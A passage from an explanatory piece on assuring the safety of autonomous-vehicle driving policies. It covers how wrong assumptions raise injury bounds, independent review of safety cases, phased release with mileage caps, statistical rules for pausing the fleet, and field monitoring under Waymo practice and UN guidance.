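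Running more rollouts does not correct a false assumption. For example, if dangerous encounters occur on one crossing in 20 instead of the assumed one in 50, the bound on injuries rises by a factor of 2.5, to about one in 1.7 million crossings. Policy C would then exceed the limit even though it had passed its test.

People are bad at finding such faults in their own arguments. At Waymo, a team separate from the people who own the evaluation methods writes the safety case, partly to find reasons its claims might be false. Another internal reviewer then checks for bias.

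AMLAS-RL also assumes the system's safety requirements are correct and leaves their justification to the wider safety case. The University of York has separate guidance, called SACE, on assuring whole autonomous systems in complex environments. Policy C's argument would be one part of that wider case, alongside arguments about hardware, cybersecurity, traffic law and misuse.

### Phased release and revoking a pass

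When Waymo approves software, it also decides how to release it. Favarò and colleagues describe excluding difficult conditions such as dense fog, introducing the software gradually across the fleet, capping total mileage and dividing the miles among cities. A mileage cap limits the harm even when the crash rate is uncertain. If the true rate were three times the limit of 1.885 injury crashes per million miles, a cap of one million miles would still keep the expected number of injury crashes below six.

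The developer should decide before release what would revoke the pass, for the same reason that the assessor sets the threshold before testing. For example, the first phase might cover one million miles, with the fleet pausing if it reaches a predetermined number of injury crashes.

| Pause after | Chance of pausing a policy at half the limit | Chance of pausing a policy at three times the limit |
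|---|---|---|
| 3 injury crashes | 7% | 92% |
| 5 injury crashes | 0.3% | 67% |

Pausing after three is the better rule here, because a needless pause wastes some time, while the second rule would let a third of the very dangerous policies continue. An operator doesn't have to prove that a policy is unsafe before stopping the fleet, and one serious crash with a clear fault in the driving may be reason enough.

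Injuries at a single kind of junction are too rare to give a timely warning. With 0.8 blind junctions per mile, a policy exactly at the limit would injure someone about once in 5.3 million miles. The fleet can test the assumptions behind the pass much sooner. If a hidden car appears at a dangerous moment in one of every 50 crossings, as assumed, the fleet should meet roughly 200 such cars in 10,000 crossings, or about 12,500 miles. If it meets 224 or more, that rate is probably wrong, since a count that high would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The assessor then recalculates the injury rate and withdraws the pass if the policy no longer meets the limit.

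Developers can monitor hard braking, sensor delays and uses of the fallback in the same way. The proposed UN guidance recorded by GlobalAutoRegs refers manufacturers to existing documents on such safety performance indicators. An indicator is only useful if someone has the authority to act on it. Under its field safety programme, Waymo can suspend the service partly or completely. The UN rules also require manufacturers to report serious events, so a regulator does not have to rely entirely on the company's decision to stop.
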